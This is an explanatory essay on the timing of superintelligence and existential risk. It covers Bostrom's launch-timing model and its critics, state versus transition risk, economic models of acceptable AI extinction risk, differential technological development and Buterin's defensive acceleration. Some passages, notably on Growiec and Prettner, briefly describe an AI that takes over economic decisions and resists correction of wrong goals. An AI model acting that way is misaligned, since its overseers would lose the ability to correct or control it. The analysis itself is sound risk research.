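Critics on the forum LessWrong called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. Even if nobody ever died after a successful launch, the risk below which launching at once is best would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. But if people gained only 20 years, that threshold would fall to about 6 per cent, and the best wait at a 50 per cent risk would grow from 9.4 to more than 19 years. The conclusion depends on superintelligence curing ageing, which nobody can test in advance.

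Who would get the cure also matters. If superintelligence gave 1,400 years of life to one person in ten and nothing to anyone else, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. The simple calculation would then favour launching at any risk below 77 per cent, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit. Some critics also feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI, and the model does not account for these.

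People might also live much longer without superintelligence. Medical researchers could slow ageing, or people could have their brains preserved after death in the hope that someone revives them later. Bostrom models the first possibility. He says that if ageing were about to slow by 90 per cent, waiting 50 years for safer AI might make sense, because fewer people would die in those 50 years than now die in ten. One critic objected that he never estimates how likely this is. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but he agreed that more progress would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting.

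The model's neglect of descendants is a more serious problem. Many people would give up part of their own lives so that their children could live, or so that humanity could continue. One critic therefore changed the model so that people would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, this change lengthens the wait from 9.4 to almost 20 years and reduces the acceptable risk at launch from 19 to about 6 per cent.

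Bostrom answers that affection works both ways. A grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want to hurry for hers, and he thinks the two wishes roughly cancel out. This argument covers love for living relatives but not the wish for humanity to continue. He agrees that people have that wish and says it would need separate analysis. He also points out that governments spend much more on current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. His critics reply that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

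Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette. But a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, and whoever launches superintelligence would be imposing the risk on eight billion people, many of whom would refuse it. Calculating what would be good for them on average, as Bostrom's model does, doesn't give anyone the right to decide on their behalf.

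One critic compared a gamble with a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies to a lottery in which a government kills 97 per cent of people at random and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Average life expectancy is the same in both. The lottery is better for future generations, because the survivors can have children, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that actively killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. He repeated that his later models include considerations that the simple one ignores. These answers explain why the lottery is worse, but they don't show that the original gamble is acceptable without the consent of the people who might die.

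Several critics expected supporters of faster AI to quote the slogan "swift to harbor" and the surgery comparison without the assumptions behind them. They wanted the abstract to say more plainly that the analysis ignores future people. Bostrom replied that the title already limits the analysis to existing people, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully accept. In his defence, his earlier work did the same for the impersonal view. But the slogan is much easier to remember than a table of waiting times, and anyone who uses it to argue for speed should also state the initial risk and rate of safety progress they assume.

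### Deaths from slower AI

Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI costs lives, and is therefore a form of murder, depends on several premises.

The medical case against slowing AI depends on AI producing treatments earlier than they would otherwise arrive, and on a slowdown delaying them. That is plausible for some diseases, but delaying AI by a year need not delay every cure by a year, because laboratories, factories and clinical trials may be the bottleneck. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, which largely shares Andreessen's conclusion, gives the example of MRI scanners. More medical research in 1925 would not have made them widely available, because they needed industries that did not yet exist, such as large plants for making liquid helium.

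For a slowdown to cause deaths, it must also delay the AI that would have prevented them. A government might restrict general-purpose models but not specialised medical software such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The essay argues that this probably wouldn't preserve most of the benefit. It predicts that general-purpose agents will do far more for health, because they could replace human workers in many kinds of job. But the same abilities make such agents dangerous, so anyone who expects AI to be powerful enough to save billions of people can't dismiss the risk by arguing that AI will be weak.

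Andreessen's claim also holds only if a slowdown would not prevent a comparable number of deaths. About 62 million people die each year, and a one-percentage-point risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Even if AI could have saved everyone who died during a year's delay, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused among people alive today if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. This compares numbers of deaths and ignores how long each person would otherwise have lived.

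The essay accepts this kind of trade-off. It supports delaying AI by a year to lower the risk by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to lower it by one. It estimates that a decade's delay would mean nearly a billion deaths. At today's death rate the figure would be about 620 million, still far more than the 80 million expected deaths that a one-point reduction in risk would prevent. The essay favours acceleration on the grounds that the risk is very low and delay would hardly reduce it, and Andreessen's case depends on something similar being true.

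Calling the deaths murder also assumes that preventing a rescue is as bad as killing. Someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint and lets the patient die has clearly harmed the patient, but a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure has not harmed anyone in the same way. A government that forbids AI research is closer to the gunman, because it uses force to stop people who want to help. But if the operation could kill everyone else in the hospital, whether a government is justified in stopping the surgeon depends on the size of the danger.

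On the impersonal view, which counts future lives, a much smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify delay. If the future could last a billion years, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one part in a billion. The threshold is about eight parts in a thousand when only deaths among people alive today count. Someone who counts future lives can therefore support a delay that is expected to add very little safety, but still needs some reason to think it would lower the risk rather than raise it.

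## How the pace of technology changes the total risk of catastrophe

Delaying new technology would make humanity safer from some dangers and less safe from others. Nuclear war could break out in any year that countries have nuclear weapons, so every extra year adds to the total risk. The danger from superintelligence would come mostly when somebody first built it, and extra time before then might help researchers make it safe.

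In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which accumulates with the time spent at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from the step to a new technology. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, calls transition risk "step risk" and treats the creation of superintelligence as the main example. Delaying that step could lower the transition risk but would add to the state risk, because people would go longer without the protection that a well-behaved superintelligence might give them.

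### How the risks add up

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a whole period gives the total hazard, and the chance of surviving the period is:

chance of survival = exp(−total hazard)

Here exp is the exponential function. If the hazard rate is constant, the total hazard is the rate multiplied by the number of years.

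Suppose humanity needs 100 years to get through a dangerous stage of technology, with a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year. The total hazard is 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, so the chance of survival is exp(−0.2), or 82 per cent. If progress were twice as fast, the stage would last 50 years and the chance would rise to 90 per cent. If progress stopped and humanity stayed at this stage for 1,000 years, the chance would fall to 14 per cent.

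Now suppose the stage ends when somebody launches a superintelligence, which has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise removes the danger for good.

| Course | Survival to the launch, per cent | Transition risk, per cent | Survival overall, per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal speed, 100 years | 82 | 10 | 74 |
| Double speed, 50 years | 90 | 10 | 81 |
| Double speed, with haste doubling the transition risk | 90 | 20 | 72 |

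Doubling the speed lowers the total risk a good deal if the transition risk stays the same, and raises it slightly if the transition risk also doubles. The two speeds are equally safe if the faster one raises the transition risk to about 18.6 per cent. All these inputs are invented, but anyone who thinks that speed makes us safer or less safe has to assume something about each of them.

### Why speed lowers state risk

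The most careful case for faster technological progress comes from Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm. Aschenbrenner summed up an earlier version of the argument in *The Risks of Stagnation*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model in which the hazard rate, *h*, depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Some technologies raise it, such as tools for engineering pathogens, and others lower it, such as vaccines. The total hazard is the sum of the hazard in every year, but one can also add it up level by level:

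total hazard = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ h(A) × 1/(dA/dt) dA

The term dA/dt is the speed of technological progress, so 1/(dA/dt) is the time humanity spends at each level of technology. Doubling the speed halves that time and so halves the danger from each level.

This is true even where new technology is making the world more dangerous. People would have passed through the riskier levels of technology anyway, and faster progress means they spend less time at each one. Because they also reach those levels sooner, they may conclude that the acceleration has put them in danger.

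In this model, people can survive indefinitely only if technology makes the world safe quickly enough. If the hazard rate starts at 0.2 per cent a year and halves every century, the total hazard over all time is only 0.29, which leaves a 75 per cent chance of surviving for ever. A hazard rate that equals 1 divided by the year falls more slowly, from 1 per cent in year 100 to 0.1 per cent in year 1,000, and leaves a 10 per cent chance of surviving those 900 years. The chance of surviving from year 100 to year 10,000 is 1 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero after that.

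If catastrophe is certain in the end, faster progress can't make it more likely but can make it happen sooner, as in Ord's example of a civilisation that destroys itself with its own invention. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten a civilisation's expected life in such cases. Their argument for faster progress therefore depends on a safe era being reachable.

### The danger of stopping

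If technology stops permanently at a level with any hazard, the total hazard grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain. At a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 350 years and to about two in a billion after 10,000.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument about stagnation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Technological progress could stall at a point where people can make devastating weapons, such as engineered pathogens, but cannot yet defend against them. The danger would then last as long as the stagnation, rather than the few decades it might otherwise take to develop defences.

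Going backwards would not necessarily help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would probably repeat the nuclear standoffs, fossil-fuelled industrialisation and biological dangers of the following century. If such shocks kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in disaster.

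If progress stopped, the time until a catastrophe would depend on the level of technology already reached. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. A society with no dangerous technology might therefore last hundreds of thousands of years. Stagnation is an urgent danger only if the present level of technology is dangerous. The post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* accepts that stagnation carries serious risks but calls the choice between stagnation and progress "a risk-risk tradeoff", in which either option could be worse.

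A ten-year pause is far less dangerous than a permanent halt. At a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year, it lowers the chance of survival by about 2 per cent. In the example above, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the transition risk from 10 per cent to less than about 8.2 per cent. We can't use the proof that endless stagnation is fatal to determine whether ten years of safety research could lower the risk that much.

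### Why richer societies might become safer

So far, the model gives no reason to expect a safe era. If technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, one could reasonably expect the trend to continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that people will pay for more safety as they get richer.

In the extended model, society can consume everything that its technology allows, or give up some consumption to lower the hazard rate, for instance by banning a dangerous process or paying for systems that detect new diseases. In the main example, the hazard rate is proportional to the level of technology multiplied by the square of the share consumed. If technology doubles and people consume twice as much, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep consumption where it was and put all the gains into safety, the share consumed halves and the hazard rate becomes 2 × ¼, or half of what it was.

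Poor societies have good reason to take the extra consumption, because it might mean enough food or a warm house. Richer societies gain less from it and have more to lose if they die. The hazard rate therefore rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea in environmental economics that pollution rises as countries industrialise and falls once they can afford to clean it up.

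Whether the hazard rate falls quickly enough depends on how fast the value of extra consumption declines. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however much consumption grows. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, and many economists estimate that it is.

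Faster growth then lowers the risk because it shortens the dangerous period and because people take more care now when they have a better future to protect. This holds even if the government doesn't care much about the distant future.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation in which the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks in about 25 years. They chose some of the inputs to put the peak at about that time, so the peak is not a prediction. In the simulation, the chance of surviving indefinitely is 65 per cent. More than nine-tenths of the remaining danger comes after the peak, because the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4 per cent a year.

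In the simulation, a ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. But the leap would do more harm than good if it carried a transition risk of more than about 1.1 per cent.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious conclusion from such models. It argues that if people prioritize safety over growth more strongly as they get richer, then safety deserves more weight than faster growth, all else being equal.

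### When safety doesn't keep up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show how acceleration could be disastrous. In their counterexample, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, which shrinks over time as policies and protective tools improve. Safety improves on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows:

hazard rate = (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^−2

Here t is time and k sets the growth of technology. If k is 0.5, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 14 per cent. If k rises to 1.5, the hazard rate falls so slowly that the total hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

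Some AI safety measures take a fixed amount of time. Negotiating a treaty, training inspectors and watching how a system behaves over several years don't necessarily go faster just because companies have better chips. The general case for speed assumes that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together, including the protections. Speeding up AI alone could be dangerous even if speeding up everything would be safe. Changing the order in which technologies arrive might reduce the risk more than changing the overall speed.

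Enthusiasts sometimes ignore this difference. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, uses the 2024 draft to support the conclusion that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't go that far. They explain that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the society they imagine safer.

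Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that society regulates well, but real societies may not. A company that builds a dangerous AI keeps much of the profit while the whole world bears the risk, so it has too little reason to be careful. One government can likewise impose a risk on all the others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could cancel or reverse the benefit of speed, but they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments already spend far too little on preventing catastrophes.

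The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a safe era will follow. He objects that people have mostly asserted, without defending the idea well, that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils". According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, he regards Aschenbrenner's 2020 model as the best argument for the idea, but notes that the danger in that model comes from consumption. The worst dangers plausibly come from new technology, in which case a society's willingness to consume less would not protect it much.

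In the 2024 draft the danger comes from technology, which answers part of Thorstad's objection, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it answers all of it. They still assume that people could lower the hazard rate by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. If that were not possible, catastrophe would be unavoidable in their model unless consumption fell to zero. The assumption is reasonable for nuclear reactors, which engineers can make safer by spending more. It is less obviously true of a pathogen that a few people could make in secret, because the rest of society could spend a great deal and still fail to stop them.

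### When speed itself adds to the danger

New technologies can also be dangerous because people are introducing them, apart from any danger in having them. To model this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). The danger of passing through a given level of technology is then proportional to:

speed^(ζ − 1)

When ζ is 0, all the risk is state risk, and doubling the speed halves it. When ζ is 1, the speed doesn't change the total risk, just as pulling the trigger six times in a minute in Russian roulette is no more dangerous than pulling it once a year for six years. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk, perhaps because people have less time to learn from one experiment before they start the next.

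Good policy can make speed safer than this suggests. If a city monitors its wastewater for new diseases, the same system protects it from one risky laboratory or from ten, so running the experiments at the same time makes protection cheaper. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model assumes that all precautions work like the wastewater system, and they warn that this exaggerates the advantage of doing things at the same time.

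If the only danger came from new technological steps (transition risk), stopping completely would be safest. A revised version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), emphasises that the world already has dangerous technologies, which pose a continuing danger (state risk). The growth rate that minimises total risk is therefore "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage from the revised paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business article, transition risk can limit the safest growth rate, but that rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

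Growth can be slower than today's without stopping, so people who agree that stagnation is dangerous can still disagree about whether to speed up or slow down. In the earlier example, suppose the transition risk is 10 per cent at normal speed and rises or falls in proportion to the speed. The safest speed is then about 1.3 times normal, though moving to that speed would raise the chance of survival by less than a percentage point. If the hazard rate before the launch were 0.05 per cent a year instead of 0.2, the safest speed would be about 0.7 times normal.

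### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction from AI people should accept for the sake of higher living standards. The paper was published in an economics journal, but the figures here come from his 2023 working paper.

In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. He calls these risk figures "completely made up". To compare the two effects, he needs a value for a year of life. Americans behave as if it is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk of losing something worth six years' consumption is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so people should use the AI.

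As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the cost of the extinction risk then equals the gain from the AI. When γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that they should continue for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a 33 per cent total risk of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the risk were 2 per cent a year instead of 1, the cost would be 12 per cent from the start, which is more than the gain, so they should never use the AI.

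In Jones's second model, people face a single risk at the moment they adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting, in per cent. Its first row uses a γ of 1.01, which is close enough to 1 for comparison.

| γ | Consumption grows 10 per cent a year | The same, and AI halves the death rate | Consumption becomes infinite at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 57.2 | 93.4 |
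| 2 | 4.9 | 29.0 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 |

Even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk when γ is 2 or 3, because well-being has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the way that extra purchases do. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Bostrom's calculations favour early launches for much the same reason.

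In this model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects the death rate. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't affect the death rate, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean faster population growth for ever, and the model counts all the additional people. It also assumes that nobody would ever find a way to lower the death rate without AI, which is hard to believe over centuries.

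Jones mentions that it may be best to wait until researchers have made AI safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) added the option of a pause to the model. Houlden later found an error in his code and, after correcting it in August 2025, reported that some pause was best in certain cases.

### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limits

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a far more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026). They consider an AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy. Growth rises from 1.75 per cent a year to perhaps 30 per cent if the AI's goals match human interests, but everyone dies if they don't.

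They also consider an AI that starts out with good goals but doesn't correct them when circumstances change. Extinction could then come long after the takeover. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and a γ of 1.5, their planner would accept even certain extinction if it came at least 196 years later. At that discount rate, well-being 196 years from now counts for about 0.3 per cent as much as well-being today. Anyone who gives future generations equal weight would not accept this.

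For immediate extinction, the results depend on γ even more than in Jones's model. The planner accepts a risk of up to 45 per cent when γ is 1, 0.28 per cent when γ is 1.5, and about 0.001 per cent when γ is 2. (The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028 per cent, but its table has 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.) In Jones's model, the limit when γ is 2 is 4.9 per cent, about 4,000 times as high, although he assumes slower growth.

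Nearly all of the gap comes from the models' different assumptions about how much people value being alive. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be barely worth living. When γ is 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. People who valued their lives that highly would avoid even small everyday risks, such as crossing a road.

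The next table repeats Growiec and Prettner's calculation with Jones's more realistic value of life. As before, it assumes 30 per cent growth and a discount rate of 3 per cent.

| γ | Risk accepted in the paper, per cent | Risk accepted with Jones's value of life, per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45 | 59 |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 8 |

The planner still accepts much less risk when γ is above 1, but the claim that people should tolerate almost no risk no longer holds. Growiec and Prettner's main recommendation, to spend much more on AI safety, is easier to defend. Reducing a risk of several per cent that everyone will die is worth a great deal of money, even if people would accept that risk if they could not reduce it.

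### The assumptions that decide the answer

Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, compares AI with a world that faces no other threat of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to this assumption in the 2025 abstract, and the assumption makes a large difference. Suppose the world without AI has a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, which a successful AI would remove. In Jones's second model, with 10 per cent growth and a γ of 2, the highest acceptable risk from AI then rises from 4.9 to 9.6 per cent. With a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent, it rises to 13.8 per cent.

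Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument depends just as much on people's ability to respond to danger. Their hazard rate eventually falls because a richer society chooses stricter rules. In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, an AI has already taken over the decisions, and if it pursues the wrong goals, it won't let anyone correct them. Output and danger could then keep rising together, and people would have no way to reduce the danger. The Kuznets curve is therefore a better guide to technologies that governments can restrict after they arrive than to an AI that escapes control.

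For someone who wants only to maximise the chance of survival, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the transition risk by more than the state risk it adds. Bostrom's timing formula makes a similar comparison, but the harm from waiting is ordinary deaths. McAleese guessed in 2022 that a superintelligence launched then would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Natural disasters add about 0.0001 percentage points a year, so if they were the only other danger, a year's delay would remove about 10,000 times as much risk as it added.

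Most of the other danger comes from people. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, of which AI accounted for ten percentage points. The remaining seven points or so average about 0.07 points a year. On these guesses, delay still lowers the total risk, because it reduces the transition risk by more than ten times as much as it adds from other dangers. Going faster would be safer only if a year of research lowered the transition risk by less than about 0.07 points, or if the other dangers were much greater than Ord thought.

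McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, and an extra year might not lower the risk from AI at all if companies advance faster than safety researchers can keep up. Other dangers may also grow, because synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology could bring transition risks of their own, as McAleese points out. If delaying AI meant that these technologies arrived before a superintelligence that could defend against them, the extra years could be far more dangerous than Ord's average suggests.

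## Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones

Speeding up or slowing down all technology doesn't change the order in which inventions arrive. Suppose researchers are on course to find a cheap way to design deadly pathogens in ten years and a vaccine against all of them in fifteen. The world would be exposed for five years. At half speed the exposure would last ten years, and at double speed two and a half. But bringing only the vaccine forward by six years would prevent the exposure entirely.

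Bostrom called this approach differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means delaying dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He doubted that anyone could prevent a technology with large commercial potential, because there are many independent governments and surveillance is limited. An imperfect ban is sometimes enough, as with ozone-destroying chemicals, where most of the ozone layer survives even if a few factories go on making them. But a single breach of a ban on microscopic robots that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone. Governments might not be able to prevent such robots for ever, but they might get defences working first.

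Bostrom later conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, unless research effectively stops. The order in which they obtain them could still matter a great deal. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that Europeans brought.

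Bans can still be part of the policy. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) compares them to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar. None of the bans Sandberg reviewed was fully effective. They tended to work when the technology needed large, visible facilities, when few people wanted it, and when one body made the decision. American export controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. Frontier AI needs huge data centres, which makes a ban easier to enforce, but demand is enormous and many companies and governments are involved.

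### Whether superintelligence should come first

In 2002 Bostrom included superintelligence among the technologies to develop sooner. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could then help with other dangers. It could, for instance, speed up work on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, and so shorten the time between the first dangerous nanobots and an adequate defence. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. In 2023 he told UnHerd that he would still like AI to arrive before any revolution in biotechnology.

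To illustrate the argument, suppose advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology and superintelligence each have an independent 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. If superintelligence comes last, humanity has to survive all three, and its chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, and removes the other two dangers if it goes well, the chance is 90 per cent.

But developing superintelligence first may leave less time to prepare for it, as Bostrom acknowledged. If the lack of time raised the risk from superintelligence above about 27 per cent, the chance of survival would fall below 73 per cent, and developing it last would be safer. The table shows how this limit depends on the other assumptions. The survival figures assume that superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk whether it comes first or last.

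| Assumption about the other dangers | Survival if AI comes last, per cent | Survival if AI comes first, per cent | Highest AI risk at which coming first is still safer, per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two risks of 10 per cent, which AI removes | 73 | 90 | 27 |
| The same, but AI only halves each of them | 73 | 81 | 19 |
| The same, but AI doubles each of them | 73 | 58 | None |
| A total risk of about 8 per cent, which AI removes | 82 | 90 | 18 |

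The third row reflects Nielsen's objection to Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence would speed up defences. It might help attackers more, and having it early would then make the other technologies more dangerous. The last row uses Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other future technologies, which McAleese adds up to about 8 per cent this century.

McAleese guessed that the risk from superintelligence starts at 50 per cent and falls by one percentage point a year. If so, and if other technologies carry an 8 per cent risk, putting superintelligence first is safer only if it gives up less than about four and a half years of safety research. That is a short time to fit in two technological revolutions. On these guesses, Bostrom's argument works only if the other dangers will arrive soon or safety research progresses slowly.

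McAleese prefers to change the order by delaying the other dangerous technologies. Superintelligence would then come first without safety researchers losing any time. But governments would have to restrain synthetic biology and nanotechnology around the world, and Bostrom turned to the order of technologies because he doubted such restraints would hold.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

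*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns Bostrom's idea into advice for governments, research funders and companies. Their summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, sorts the relevant technologies into four groups, with an example of each from electricity.

| Group | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-increasing | Causes gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | Coal power plants |
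| Safety | Modifies the risky technology to make it less harmful | Equipment that captures a plant's carbon dioxide |
| Defensive | Reduces the danger without modifying the risky technology | Sea walls |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar panels |

Early support for a substitute can help lower its price, as it did with solar power. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar panel falls by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever shipped doubles. After ten doublings, a panel costs about a tenth of its original price. Early buyers who paid too much for their electricity therefore helped make panels cheap for everyone else.

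Safety technologies often work badly when engineers add them late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use. Many officers resented the locks, the armed forces were slow to install them, and Sandberg reports that the military may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

Quantum computers could eventually break most of the encryption now in use, so cryptographers are developing new codes before the machines are powerful enough to do so. They need to finish several years ahead, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them later.

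In biology, companies that sell DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and researchers can work on vaccines against whole families of viruses. Sandberg's example for AI is alignment research, which tries to make systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Powerful AI could be disastrous if it arrived before anyone had a reliable way to do that.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularised the idea among technologists with a 2023 essay, *My Techno-Optimism*. He calls his version "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that defence and decentralisation belong together, because people who can easily defend themselves don't need a strong protector who might stay in power permanently. If he is right, better defences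 would also reduce the pressure for the world government that Thiel fears.

He would support air filters, tests that detect a new virus in a single breath, wastewater monitoring, and vaccines that any modern hospital could make from published instructions. For computers, he wants cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else. To help people judge what is true, he favours prediction markets and Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users add corrections to posts.

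Several of these defences would work against a disease that nobody had predicted, and none has to be perfect. Suppose each person with a new virus would normally infect three others. If filters and ventilation halved that to 1.5, and masks and home testing cut it by another 40 per cent, each case would lead to 0.9 new ones and the outbreak would die out without a vaccine or a lockdown.

Buterin thinks the best objection to his 2023 essay came from people who work on AI safety. They said his programme would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but it might be only three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. They argued that the world couldn't build all these defences in time, so somebody would also have to slow the dangerous technology.

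Buterin, the best-known champion of defensive acceleration, largely accepts this and isn't sure that speeding up defences will be enough. He first suggests making people legally liable for damage that AI causes, starting with users, because they decide what to do with it. He would consider extending liability to anyone whose equipment an AI hijacks, which would give hospitals and power companies a reason to secure their computers. If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI computers would contain a chip that let them run only if three international bodies gave their approval each week.

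### Money and results so far

According to the careers group 80,000 Hours, Buterin's essay inspired a programme at Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups. In 2024 the programme offered $250,000 of investment to people who wanted to start defensive technology companies. That is enough to begin work on an air filter or a virus test, but far too little to supply them across a country.

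DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a larger test, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and teams built AI systems to find and repair them without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average, and the top three teams shared $8.5 million in prizes.

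These are good results for the money, and software companies can use the same methods outside the competition. But an attacker with the same system would have found the same 54 flaws, and 11 of them would still have been unfixed.

### Technologies that help both sides

Many other technologies can help both attackers and defenders. Nielsen gives the example of the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in the 1980s. The shield would only have shot down incoming missiles, but if the United States no longer had to fear retaliation, it might have been more willing to strike first. The Soviet Union might also have done something rash before the shield was ready. Even a vaccine can support an attack if the attackers vaccinate their own side before they release the disease.

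People also disagree about which technologies are protective. Bostrom's 2002 list included surveillance, which could help enforce a ban. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase the danger unless somebody designs it very carefully. He also thinks some AI safety research has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. This is easy to believe, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product.

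Bostrom regarded a technology as neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country develops it and gains a useful lead. This is poor guidance for rival governments, since each will consider itself the responsible one.

Supporters can reply that many cases are much clearer than a missile shield. Nielsen himself accepts fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft as protective. Technology for cleaning indoor air would also be hard to use as a weapon. A sensible funder would start with technologies like these, which act directly on the danger and have few other uses. It would also ask independent experts to review the harder cases regularly. This approach leaves plenty to do in public health but less in AI, where better methods of controlling a model can quickly become part of a more capable one.

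### Predicting which technologies protect

Inventors and governments have often misjudged what a technology would do. When asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Hiram Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how different surfaces reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in his results and let him publish them, and American engineers used a translation to design stealth aircraft. Research funders will also make mistakes, since even Cold War censors failed to recognise a military technology.

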